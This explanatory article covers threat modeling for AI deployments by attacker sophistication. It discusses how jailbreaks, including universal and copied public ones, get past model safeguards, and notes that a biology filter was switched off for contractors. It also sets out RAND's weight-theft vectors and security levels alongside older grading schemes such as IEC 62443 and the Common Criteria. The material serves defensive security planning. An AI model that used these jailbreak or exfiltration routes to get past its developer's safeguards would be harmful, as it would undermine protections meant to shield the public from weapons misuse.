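# Threat Modeling AI Deployments by Attacker Sophistication

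## What is an attacker tier, and what does it describe?

An attacker tier ranks a person or group by the resources they can bring to an attack: skill, people, money, time and prior access. AI developers use these tiers, explicitly or implicitly, to decide how much protection a model needs. Some people will try to use a model to cause harm, for instance by asking a chatbot how to make a weapon. Others may try to steal the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer.

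No protection works equally well against everyone. A content filter may stop a curious user at the first attempt but only delay a skilled team by a few days, and a locked server room doesn't stop an employee who has the key. A company's statement that its model is protected is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which attackers the model is protected from.

### The parts of a threat model

In a threat model, security engineers state what they are protecting, from whom, which routes of attack they are defending against, and what harm they want to prevent. They also list what they have decided to leave out.

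Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) contains an unusually complete description of an attacker tier. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is its name for a stricter set of protections, which it first activated for Claude Opus 4. The security measures were meant to protect the model's weights from attackers including hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, and employees without access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic considered six routes of attack, including malware on employees' laptops, tampered software libraries, and break-ins at its offices. It was concerned that people with, say, an undergraduate science degree could end up with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

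In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic excluded state programs that target the company specifically and employees who can get into the systems that handle the weights. It excluded the states because it expected testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. That reasoning holds for a state that keeps the weights it steals, but not for one that passes them on to somebody with less skill and more to gain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, so a threat model needs a date as well as a list of attackers.

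### Misuse through the product, and theft of the weights

Misuse happens through the product itself. The attacker opens an account, types requests as any customer would, and tries to get help that the developer means to withhold. The safeguards against misuse are training the model to refuse such requests, filtering each request and answer, identity checks, account bans and monitoring.

An attacker usually needs a jailbreak, an input that makes the model give help its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks vary widely in what they yield, and Anthropic has pointed out that developers and governments have no agreed framework for grading their severity. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across most requests in a domain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines the term strictly, as a procedure that turns any question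 into a prompt whose answer matches what unrestricted access would give. Anthropic requires only detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain.

Anthropic explained in a February 2026 risk report why universality matters. Making a biological weapon takes months, and a non-expert would probably need dozens of answers spread over weeks or longer. A trick that works only once, or that makes the model's answers noticeably worse, is therefore of limited use. Anthropic admits it may be wrong, since someone could perhaps extract a full plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

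An attacker who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. The American research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words.

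A stolen copy of a model also lacks most of its safeguards, because the filters, identity checks, bans and monitors run on systems that the developer controls. Refusal training is part of the weights, but whoever holds the weights can train it out. For that reason, Anthropic thinks it may be difficult or impossible for a model with released weights to pass the company's tests of resistance to misuse. The developer also cannot patch a stolen copy or take it back. Every claim about misuse safeguards therefore rests on the assumption that the developer still controls the weights, which evaluators do not always test alongside the safeguards. For example, the British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* leaves model theft out of scope.

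Insiders can take either route. An insider is a person with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who abuses it or gives in to outside pressure. Several of the methods RAND catalogued require no hacking, such as bribery, extortion, or getting a candidate hired at the company. RAND's 32 interviewees disagreed about many methods of attack but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Anthropic classifies insiders as "basic" or "sophisticated" based only on whether they have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights, so their skill doesn't affect the classification.

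Attackers don't need to steal an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Every user then has the same access a thief would have. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies once the weights are public. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, stresses that the developer cannot reverse the decision and can no longer monitor how people use the model, update its filters or shut it down. Zhang also cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that is right, a filter on a closed model may withhold a given ability for only about that long, unless the developers of open-weight models also withhold it.

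### What a tier measures

An attacker tier describes an attacker's capabilities and resources. RAND sorts attacking operations into five categories of operational capacity. Each category's title names a kind of actor only as an example, and the definition, which is based on resources, takes precedence. Zhang profiles attackers by six attributes (skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organization, infrastructure, money and time) and leaves out who the attacker is or works for.

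Labels based on motive, such as "terrorist", make poor tiers because they cover too wide a range of resources. By Zhang's figures, the 2010 stabbing of a British member of parliament cost the attacker at most about $75, while the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million, in 2026 dollars, on its program to make the nerve agent sarin. A safeguard against "terrorists" might have to deal with either kind of attacker.

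Motive still matters for forecasting who will attack and how long they will persist. Clymer and colleagues include it in their risk model as a distribution of how much time would-be attackers are willing to devote. Means and motive are not fully separate in this case, because a committed amateur effectively has more time than an indifferent one.

Informally, the tiers run from casual to state-level. A casual attacker might have a $20 monthly subscription and a jailbreak copied from a forum, and give up within the hour when it fails. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes real cases from the higher tiers, drawn from activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

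Opportunistic attackers take whatever they find exposed. One suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Determined attackers pick a target and keep trying to reach it. A Russian-speaking criminal who wanted access to an unreleased Claude model attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days in one campaign, and tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, all without success.

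At the state level, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels. It wanted to infect the devices of particular guests, including Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Such an indirect approach mostly makes sense for an attacker that has staff and patience and doesn't need a quick profit.

A tier indicates what a safeguard has to withstand, not how much damage follows if the safeguard fails. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed a year of Anthropic's investigations and found patterns inconsistent with judging an attacker's risk by technical sophistication.

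### Gaining ability and getting past the safeguards

The word "novice" is ambiguous. It can mean a person who knows little about biology, and so could gain a great deal from a model's help, or a person who knows little about AI systems, and so has little chance of getting past a filter. Someone can be a novice in one sense but not the other. A programmer who breaks filters for fun may have no idea how to culture a bacterium. One of Zhang's worked profiles describes the reverse case, a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone and has little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots.

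Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. The definition leaves out skill with jailbreaks, which they measure separately. They first estimate how a novice's chance of causing harm grows with the time spent on the whole attempt. Hired testers then attack the safeguards, and the researchers record how many harmful requests each tester gets answered for each hour of effort. Evading the safeguards adds hours to the attempt, and they estimate how many people would still go through with it. The result is cautious only if the testers are, on average, better at evasion than the novices they represent. Clymer and colleagues list this as an explicit claim for the developer to defend.

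Company tests often measure only one of these abilities. Anthropic ran a trial of uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing a given harm compared with the tools already available. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on the graders' rubric, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, although every participant's plan had critical failures. Anthropic had removed the safeguards from the version they used, so the trial provides evidence about who gains from the model but did not test who could have bypassed those safeguards.

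The company's bug bounty has the opposite limitation. It pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which hackers must demonstrate on eight harmful biology questions. The award doesn't depend on whether the winner could use the answers.

Evasion skill is also much easier to borrow. A jailbreak is often just text, so a novice can paste in one that an expert found. Anthropic thinks the most likely version of the threat is someone using a publicly known universal jailbreak to get persistent help. Laboratory skill is probably harder to copy, though Anthropic notes that experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters.

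### One biology filter, several attackers

Claude Opus 4 launched in May 2025 with a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, and there is now some evidence of how well such a filter works against different people.

The filter works best against a person with no training in biology who relies on a public jailbreak. According to Anthropic, many well-known jailbreaks defeat the refusal training of most current models, and the filter is meant to catch what refusal training lets through. An experienced jailbreaker is harder to stop. In Anthropic's early testing, experts needed significant effort to discover new universal jailbreaks, but bounty hunters and other testers did find a small number that might have worked.

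Working scientists met much less resistance. In two cases from 2026 that Anthropic describes, researchers used Claude to design or modify toxins, and the filter hardly interfered. Their aims were at least partly medical, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. Anthropic had built the filter to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and deliberately left research on novel compounds outside its scope. Expertise did not exempt researchers from the filter, though. It covers adapting bird flu to mammals, and a researcher planning such experiments ended up doing the work on Anthropic's weakest models.

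Prior access belongs among the resources that define a tier, because it can let an attacker avoid a safeguard without any skill. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filter did not run on contractors' conversations for the eleven months up to April 2026. A malicious contractor with no talent for jailbreaks would have had an easier time than the best bounty hunter. Anyone with a stolen copy of the weights could also run the model without the filter.

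The AI Security Institute advises developers to name the attackers they have in mind and the assumptions they are making when they state what a safeguard must do. An honest statement for this filter would be fairly narrow. The filter should keep people who have no biological training and rely on public jailbreaks from getting sustained help with known biological weapons, provided that it is on for their account and nobody has stolen the model's weights.

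## How did computer security grade attackers before AI?

Security engineers had to specify which attackers they were defending against long before they had model weights to protect. Operators of industrial plants, makers of security products and the US military all needed a way to grade attackers. RAND's levels for AI companies draw on this tradition.

### Security levels for industrial plants

ISA/IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places like power stations and chemical plants. It has four security levels, SL1 to SL4, separate from the RAND levels that use the same letters. ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles*, a white paper from an alliance within the International Society of Automation, defines each level by the kind of violation a system should withstand.

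| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| SL2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| SL4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

Motivation here means how badly attackers want to succeed, whatever their reasons. All four attributes rise between SL2 and SL3, but only resources and motivation rise between SL3 and SL4. An SL4 attacker is therefore no more skilled than an SL3 attacker, but has more resources and is less likely to give up.

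SL1 mostly covers accidents and idle meddling, though it sounds like protection against weak attackers. ISASecure's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024), from a program that certifies industrial products, recommends SL2 as the minimum because SL1 doesn't address intentional attacks.

Guides to the standard often add examples of typical attackers for each level, but they don't always agree. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* puts cybercrime at SL2, while OT Security Notes' *IEC 62443 SL mapping* (2026) puts organized crime at SL3. Both could be right, since some criminals work alone with bought tools and others run well-funded teams.

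Each level has a list of required countermeasures. According to O'Reilly's *Appendix 5 Additions to the IEC 62433 Standard*, a system must identify its human users at every level. Multifactor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, becomes mandatory for access from untrusted networks at SL3 and from any network at SL4.

A level applies to one zone of a plant, or to a connection between zones, so a site can have several. The owner chooses a target level for each zone after assessing the risks. The standard distinguishes this target from the level a component can support and from the level the finished system achieves. A plant that buys SL3-capable controllers but leaves the default passwords in place has not achieved SL3.

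### Scoring an attack under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products, from login software to office printers. A manufacturer states what its product should resist, and an independent evaluator looks for ways to break it. For each attack that works, the evaluator estimates the "attack potential" it requires by adding up points for five factors. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives these values:

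| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
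| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. "Sensitive" knowledge circulates only within particular teams at the manufacturer, and "critical" knowledge among a few individuals. The window of opportunity measures how much access to the product the attack needs. If an attacker could never get enough access, the attack counts as impossible and receives no score.

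A total of 0 to 9 points is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. ISO/IEC (2026) is a newer edition of the methodology, but Combitech's *Current certifications* still lists certificates numbered 2026 that use the 2022 edition.

The methodology includes a worked example about guessing a pass number. Users log in at terminals with a number of four to six digits. The system rejects numbers that repeat a digit and runs such as 7-6-5-4-3. In the worst case, a user picks a four-digit number. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit numbers without a repeated digit. Excluding the 14 runs (seven ascending and seven descending) leaves 5,026 valid numbers.

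The terminal locks for an hour after six failed attempts, but the count resets after five minutes. A patient attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without triggering the lock. On average the attacker needs to try half of the possible numbers, or 2,513 guesses, which takes about 42 hours.

Forty-two hours is more than a day and less than a week, so elapsed time scores 1. A layman can type in numbers without special equipment or inside knowledge, so expertise, equipment and knowledge each score 0. Nobody guards the terminals or limits how long a person can use them, so the window of opportunity also scores 0 and the total is 1.

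Common Criteria reaches the same total, but its scoring is slightly inconsistent. It describes the access as "easy", which is worth 1 point and should bring the total to 2. "Easy" also means less than a day of access, so a strict evaluator might choose "moderate" and reach 5. The example then classifies the attack as below Basic, although the rating table has nothing below Basic. None of this changes the verdict, because any total up to 9 fails the product at every certification level. It would matter for an attack near a boundary, where one evaluator could score 13 and another 14.

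Manufacturers can apply for one of five levels of vulnerability analysis. The lowest two require a product to resist Basic attacks, and the next three require it to resist Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High attacks respectively. Suppose a product is being evaluated for the top level and an expert (6 points) breaks it within a month (4), using sensitive design information (7), moderate access (4) and standard equipment (0). The attack scores 21 points, which rates it as High, so the product fails, though it could still pass at the level below.

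A certificate gives a buyer little information about attackers above its level. Under *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from FMV, the Swedish certification body, an evaluation at the second level excludes attacks that need Moderate potential or more. The evaluator only has to report remaining weaknesses in Enhanced-Basic, the category just above the one tested.

The points are also less precise than they look. Common Criteria describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them for different technologies. It also warns that weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit together, because exploiting one can expose another. Scoring each weakness separately would miss this.

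Another difficulty is that finding an attack can be much harder than repeating it. The general table combines the two in one score, but the version for smart cards scores them separately. According to GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from an industry body for secure devices, more than four months of work earns 6 points if spent finding the attack and 10 if spent repeating it. GlobalPlatform is especially concerned about attacks that scale, such as a method that recovers the secret key from one device and can then easily be repeated on others.

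Jailbreaks that novices copy from experts raise the same problem. Once somebody publishes an attack, it takes much less effort to carry out, so a product can lose its resistance to weak attackers without changing. The *Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2026) from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the working group that maintains the international version of the standard, lists a project to apply attack potential to deep learning.

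### The Pentagon's six tiers

*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a 2013 report by a Defense Science Board task force advising the US Department of Defense, grades attackers mainly by how they get the vulnerabilities they exploit. Attackers in Tiers I and II mostly use known vulnerabilities, those in Tiers III and IV discover new ones, and those in Tiers V and VI create them.

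Tier I attackers rely on malicious code that other people wrote. At the time, attack toolkits cost between $40 and $4,000. Tier II attackers can write their own tools, but only to exploit publicly known flaws. Tier III attackers find flaws that nobody has reported, often to steal data they can sell. Tier IV attackers work in larger, well-funded teams that do this professionally for a state or criminal organization.

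Tier V attackers are states that tamper with products during design, manufacture or delivery. Tier VI states can combine hacking with all their other military and intelligence capabilities, including bribery and blackmail, and can run many such operations at once. The task force thought that only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, had reached the top two tiers. Reaching them can take billions of dollars and years of work.

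The task force's example of a top-tier operation predates modern computer networks. Soviet engineers bugged sixteen IBM typewriters that went into the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. They replaced a metal bar in each machine with a lookalike that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The Americans found out only after a tip from another country's intelligence service. Even then, about 25 engineers working six days a week with X-ray equipment needed months to recover the machines and discover the device. Fixing the typewriter's known flaws would not have helped, because the Soviets had added a new one.

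The task force recommended a different response for each pair of tiers. Good defenses can stop attackers in Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, an organization must both fix known vulnerabilities and plan for the consequences of a successful attack. No one can fully defend against the states in Tiers V and VI, so the United States should also deter them by threatening retaliation.

The claim about the lowest tiers describes what good defenses could do, but the Pentagon had not achieved even that. Its own red teams, which test its networks by attacking them, invariably got in using Tier I and II methods.

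### Rating attacks versus describing attackers

The Common Criteria rates an attack that an evaluator has found, whereas ISA/IEC 62443 and the Defense Science Board describe an attacker before anyone has attacked. A Common Criteria score measures the minimum skill, time and access needed to make that attack work. The Defense Science Board's tiers are closer to a maximum, because they describe what an attacker could do if it had to.

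Investigators can easily confuse the sophistication of an attack with that of the attacker. The Defense Science Board expected top-tier attackers to use the simplest method that works, both to save their best techniques and to hide among the many weaker attackers. A crude attack is therefore only weak evidence of a crude attacker. A phishing email is a Tier I method, but its sender could be a teenager or an intelligence service. States may also work through hired or allied groups, giving a middle-tier group abilities it could not have developed itself.

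Describing attackers in advance is useful for planning, since a plant owner has to buy equipment before an attack happens. But somebody must then judge which countermeasures would stop the attacker described, and the description doesn't provide a way to test that judgment. The Pentagon's task force looked in industry, academia and government for measures that could directly determine or predict a system's security, and found none.

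Under the Common Criteria, evaluators test a product only against the attacks they think of, so undiscovered attacks are not scored. A product can therefore pass because it is strong or because its evaluators missed attacks that future attackers will think of.

Manufacturers can also use the Common Criteria point table in advance. They list the attacks that the product must withstand, score each one, and choose a certification level that covers the highest score. This is the same kind of forecast that the plant owner makes, though in terms of specific attacks.

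Motivation is also easier to include in a forecast than in a test. The definitions of the industrial levels include it, but the Common Criteria's table assigns it no points. The Common Criteria states that motivated attackers are likely to acquire more skill and resources, but that it is difficult to derive the probability of an attack from motivation except at the extremes.

### Fixed levels or self-set targets

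General cybersecurity guidance has moved away from fixed levels. RAND describes a trend toward guiding each organization to define its own requirements, and gives the Cybersecurity Framework as an example. In version 2.0, NIST (2024), the US standards institute, explicitly rejects a one-size-fits-all approach because organizations differ in the risks they face, how much risk they will accept, and their goals. The framework is meant for organizations of any size, in any sector or country, and a single set of graded requirements would probably not suit both a small charity and a national bank.

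Under the framework, an organization describes its present security in a "Current Profile" and the results it wants in a "Target Profile". It then compares the two and plans how to close the gap. A profile can cover the whole organization or something as narrow as ransomware attacks on its financial systems. The framework's four "Tiers", from Partial to Adaptive, grade how rigorously an organization manages risk, not how capable its attackers are. An organization could reach the highest tier and still decide, after careful thought, to defend only against casual attackers.

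The strongest argument for this flexibility is that protection costs money, and not everything needs the same level of protection. The Defense Science Board believed the military could not afford to protect every system against the most advanced attackers. It recommended isolating a small part of the force, such as 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, and protecting it to a much higher standard. RAND acknowledges that a fixed list of requirements can also distract an organization from its own problems.

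The argument for fixed levels is that they let outsiders compare organizations. RAND warns that organizations that set their own requirements can end up with "wildly different conceptions" of robust security. That may be fine when each organization mainly bears its own losses, as a shop does when it underinvests in security and gets robbed.

Letting a company choose its own security target is a problem when the harm falls on other people. An AI company whose model weights are stolen loses some of what it spent on training, but if the thief uses the model to make a weapon, the victims had no say in the company's target. A company that considers only its own losses will aim too low. If every company also describes its target in its own terms, the public can't easily tell which companies have aimed too low.

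I think the case for a common scale is stronger for AI companies than for most organizations, but a common scale doesn't require everyone to meet the same level. ISA/IEC 62443 defines fixed levels and lets plant owners choose among them. Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* explains that the owner's risk assessment determines the target. An outsider who learns that the owner of a chemical plant chose SL2 knows roughly which attackers the owner had in mind and can argue for SL3 instead.

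As a compromise, NIST lets organizations with shared interests publish a "Community Profile", a common baseline for a sector or a type of threat that each organization can then adapt. The Defense Science Board similarly proposed "building codes" for military networks, which would let each service tailor its networks as long as they all met the same minimum standards.

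## How do RAND's attacker categories and security levels work?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), sorts attacks on AI companies into five categories and describes the security a company would need to stop each one. Most discussions of weight theft now use its terms. The report covers only theft of the weights, not misuse through the product, so a company could reach a high RAND level and still run a chatbot that is easy to jailbreak.

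### Five categories of attacking operation

Operational capacity, or OC, measures the resources behind an attack.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | What they have at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, but no access to the company |
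| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and so on | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, and the ability to intercept communications |
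| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The state resources of OC4, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The figures are upper limits, because each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the one described. Suppose three skilled hackers spend two months and $50,000 on an attack. They exceed OC2 in people, time and money, so they belong in OC3, along with a ten-person gang that has a $1 million budget. Nevo and colleagues describe the categories as thresholds along a continuum and acknowledge that a single scale simplifies attackers who differ in several ways.

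The scale grades operations, so the same organization can appear at several levels. A capable hacker group falls into OC2 when it attacks widely without picking a target. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of their operations reach OC5. A company that expects a foreign state to attack it therefore has to guess how high a priority it is for that state.

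The budget covers only one operation. An OC4 team has at most $10 million for 100 people working for a year, or $100,000 per person, which leaves little for developing new tools. The state behind the team has usually paid for the tools already and can reuse them. Nevo and colleagues therefore caution against judging whether a state could afford an attack by adding up the cost of developing every part from scratch.

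OC3 is the most mixed category. Nevo and colleagues group disgruntled researchers with criminal gangs because a company has to invest about as much to stop one as the other. The measures against each only partly overlap, so a company that follows the OC3 recommendations has to adopt both sets. Each category also includes the capacities of those below it, so a company that plans for states must plan for insiders too.

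### From a method of attack to a security level

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies and four more had worked at such companies, so more than half of the group had inside experience. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, six came from the security industry, and two specialized in insider threats. The inside experience probably made the recommendations more realistic, but it also gave a lot of influence to companies that would have to pay for them.

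The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. Seven involve physical access, from planting a malicious USB device to a military takeover. Five involve human intelligence, such as bribery, and five are specific to AI, such as distillation, in which the attacker trains a new model to imitate the answers of the original. The other 21 fall into six categories:

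- running unauthorized code
- stealing passwords and other credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system
- getting at data or networks by unusual means, such as wiretaps
- tampering with suppliers

Nevo and colleagues found real cases of most of these attacks. They included an attack without public evidence only if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said it had happened in secret.

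The experts next estimated how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means a chance above 80%. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if several steps remain.

Experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on the combined ones, and some discussed them at workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. The published scores are rough averages that also reflect comments without numbers. The researchers excluded opinions that documented attacks contradicted.

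RAND defines five security levels, one for each category of attacker. The scores help determine which level each countermeasure belongs to. A countermeasure against an attack vector belongs at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector.

Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. A score of 1 means that an amateur or a lone professional has at most a 20% chance of success, and a 4 means that the most capable OC3 attackers have a 60% to 80% chance. Countermeasures against bribery start at RAND SL3 because OC3 is the first category that scores above 1.

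At that level, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. It also recommends training employees to report suspicious behavior, citing a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of those cases, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. Even authorized staff can no longer read the weights directly, which limits what a bribed researcher could hand over.

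The rule sets the baseline defense, and higher levels add to it. At RAND SL4, people with direct access to the weights go through a program similar to the US military's for staff who handle nuclear weapons. The company also periodically tests employees' integrity.

Under this rule, RAND SL2 has no insider threat program because OC2 attackers rarely manage to recruit an insider, but Nevo and colleagues warn that insiders are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company at RAND SL2 might have little protection against its own staff even if it is well protected against an outsider with $10,000.

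Getting a spy hired at the company is harder than bribing someone who already works there. It scores 1 for the first three categories, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so specific countermeasures start at RAND SL4. Nevo and colleagues count eight vectors of this kind, which matter only against OC4 and OC5:

- getting a spy hired
- using leverage over the organization
- evading physical access controls
- breaking into protected hardware
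- armed break-ins
- planting backdoors in security products or protocols
- side-channel attacks, which pick up signals that leak from the equipment
- model extraction, which reconstructs the weights from the model's answers

RAND's table has a ninth attack, military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5, and the report's summary gives the number as "about a dozen". Under either count, a company has to consider these attacks if it plans for states, but not if it plans only for criminals and insiders.

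Besides the scores, Nevo and colleagues considered how countermeasures work together, and they revised the lists repeatedly after consulting the experts. Applying the rule mechanically to the table would therefore not reproduce the five levels exactly.

### The five RAND levels

For each level, the researchers described a benchmark, a list of the measures they estimate a system at that level needs at minimum. Each benchmark includes all the measures in the ones below it.

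| Level | Definition: a system that... | Typical measures | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND SL1 | "can likely thwart" amateur attempts | Multifactor login; software updates within about two weeks; a log of access to the weights | – |
| RAND SL2 | "can likely thwart most" professional opportunistic efforts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; hardware security keys; a penetration test by an outside firm | – |
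| RAND SL3 | "can likely thwart" cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | No direct reading of the weights; two people to approve changes to sensitive code; an insider threat program | 2 |
| RAND SL4 | "can likely thwart most" standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Weights in physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; no phones or laptops nearby | 4 |
| RAND SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the attacks to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network or specialized sealed hardware; armed guards; nobody alone with the system | 8 |

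Up to RAND SL4, a system can "likely" stop the attackers in question, but the definition of RAND SL5 requires only a plausible claim that it can. Nevo and colleagues don't attach a percentage to "likely" at any level. They estimate the chance that a bribe works at a company with basic security, but not the chance that a criminal gang defeats a company at RAND SL3.

The first two levels mostly require ordinary good practice, and at RAND SL1 the security team can be a single person. From RAND SL3 on, the company has to assume that attackers have access or abilities it doesn't know about. Its security team must have at least two dozen people, or 5% of all staff if that is more, and at least one member must have first-hand experience with the kind of attacker that states employ.

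At RAND SL4, the team has about 100 people, including at least ten with that experience. The company also stops relying on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. One measure is confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip decrypts the weights and runs only approved code. Popular machine learning platforms would probably fail the security review at this level because they depend on so much outside software.

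RAND's SL5 was not achievable in 2024, and Nevo and colleagues thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

### Slowing down a theft

The size of the weights makes them easier to defend. The largest models already took up a terabyte or more in 2024, and a company can make that much data very slow to move. RAND gives companies three options for letting researchers work with the weights at RAND SL3. They can approve a small set of functions that are hard to abuse, let researchers run any code on a server that limits its output, or put the researchers on an isolated network in a secure room.

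RAND's example of the second option is a server that releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need about 285 years to copy one terabyte.

An imperfect copy could still be useful to a thief, though. Models still work decently when each weight is compressed to four bits, and part of a model might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size. That cuts the estimated time for the theft to about 28 years, which is still too long for most thieves.

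RAND's other example is much less secure. Each approved researcher could be allowed one gigabyte a month, with a limit of, say, 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 50 gigabytes a month, and would have a useful tenth of a one-terabyte model in two months. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights per year, which the attacker would exceed within the first week at that rate. A company using individual allowances would also need a much lower total limit.

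At RAND SL4, the company enforces the limit on data transfer speed with hardware, such as cables that can't carry much data, so an attacker who takes over the server's software still can't raise it. At this level, the limit applies to every continuous connection between the protected setup and the outside world.

This defense depends on models staying large. RAND notes that it may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous enough to need protection.

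### Independent layers

RAND defines an independent security layer as one that should remain secure even if every other layer fails completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, RAND considers the whole system to have failed. Many systems with several defenses don't meet this definition. For example, a network filter and an alarm aren't independent layers if the same administrator's password can switch off both.

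The main reason for more layers is the zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. RAND reports that zero-days sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An OC2 attacker could spend its whole budget on one of the cheapest, while an OC3 gang could buy several. OC4 and OC5 attackers can have many at once. As an example of how they get them, RAND cites a Chinese law that requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the maker.

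An attacker with a single zero-day might get through one layer and be stopped by the next. Modest layering can stop an attacker with two zero-days, but RAND warns that it may fail against an attacker with 50. RAND cites this as a reason to raise the number of layers from two to four and then to eight, but it doesn't calculate how many layers each attacker could defeat. The choice of eight is best read as an expert judgment that the top level needs a lot of redundancy.

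### Limits of the scores and benchmarks

Each score describes a single operation, so it can understate the risk from repeated attempts. Suppose that criminal gangs each have a 15% chance of getting a spy hired at an AI company. That chance scores 1, so the benchmark for RAND SL3 doesn't have to address this vector. If ten gangs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Nevo and colleagues point out that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, but the rule for placing countermeasures doesn't account for the number of attempts. A company that attracts many attackers should probably look at vectors with a score of 1 too.

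The scores also assume that the victim is an average technology company with roughly RAND SL1 security, so they would usually be too high for a better-defended company. The exception is an attack aimed at a specific defense, such as breaking into protected hardware, because the experts assumed that the defense was in place.

Each score represents the attacker in that category who is most capable at that type of attack. This matters most for OC3, where the score for bribery may reflect a well-funded espionage firm and the score for finding zero-days may reflect a skilled criminal gang, so one OC3 attacker may not be good at both.

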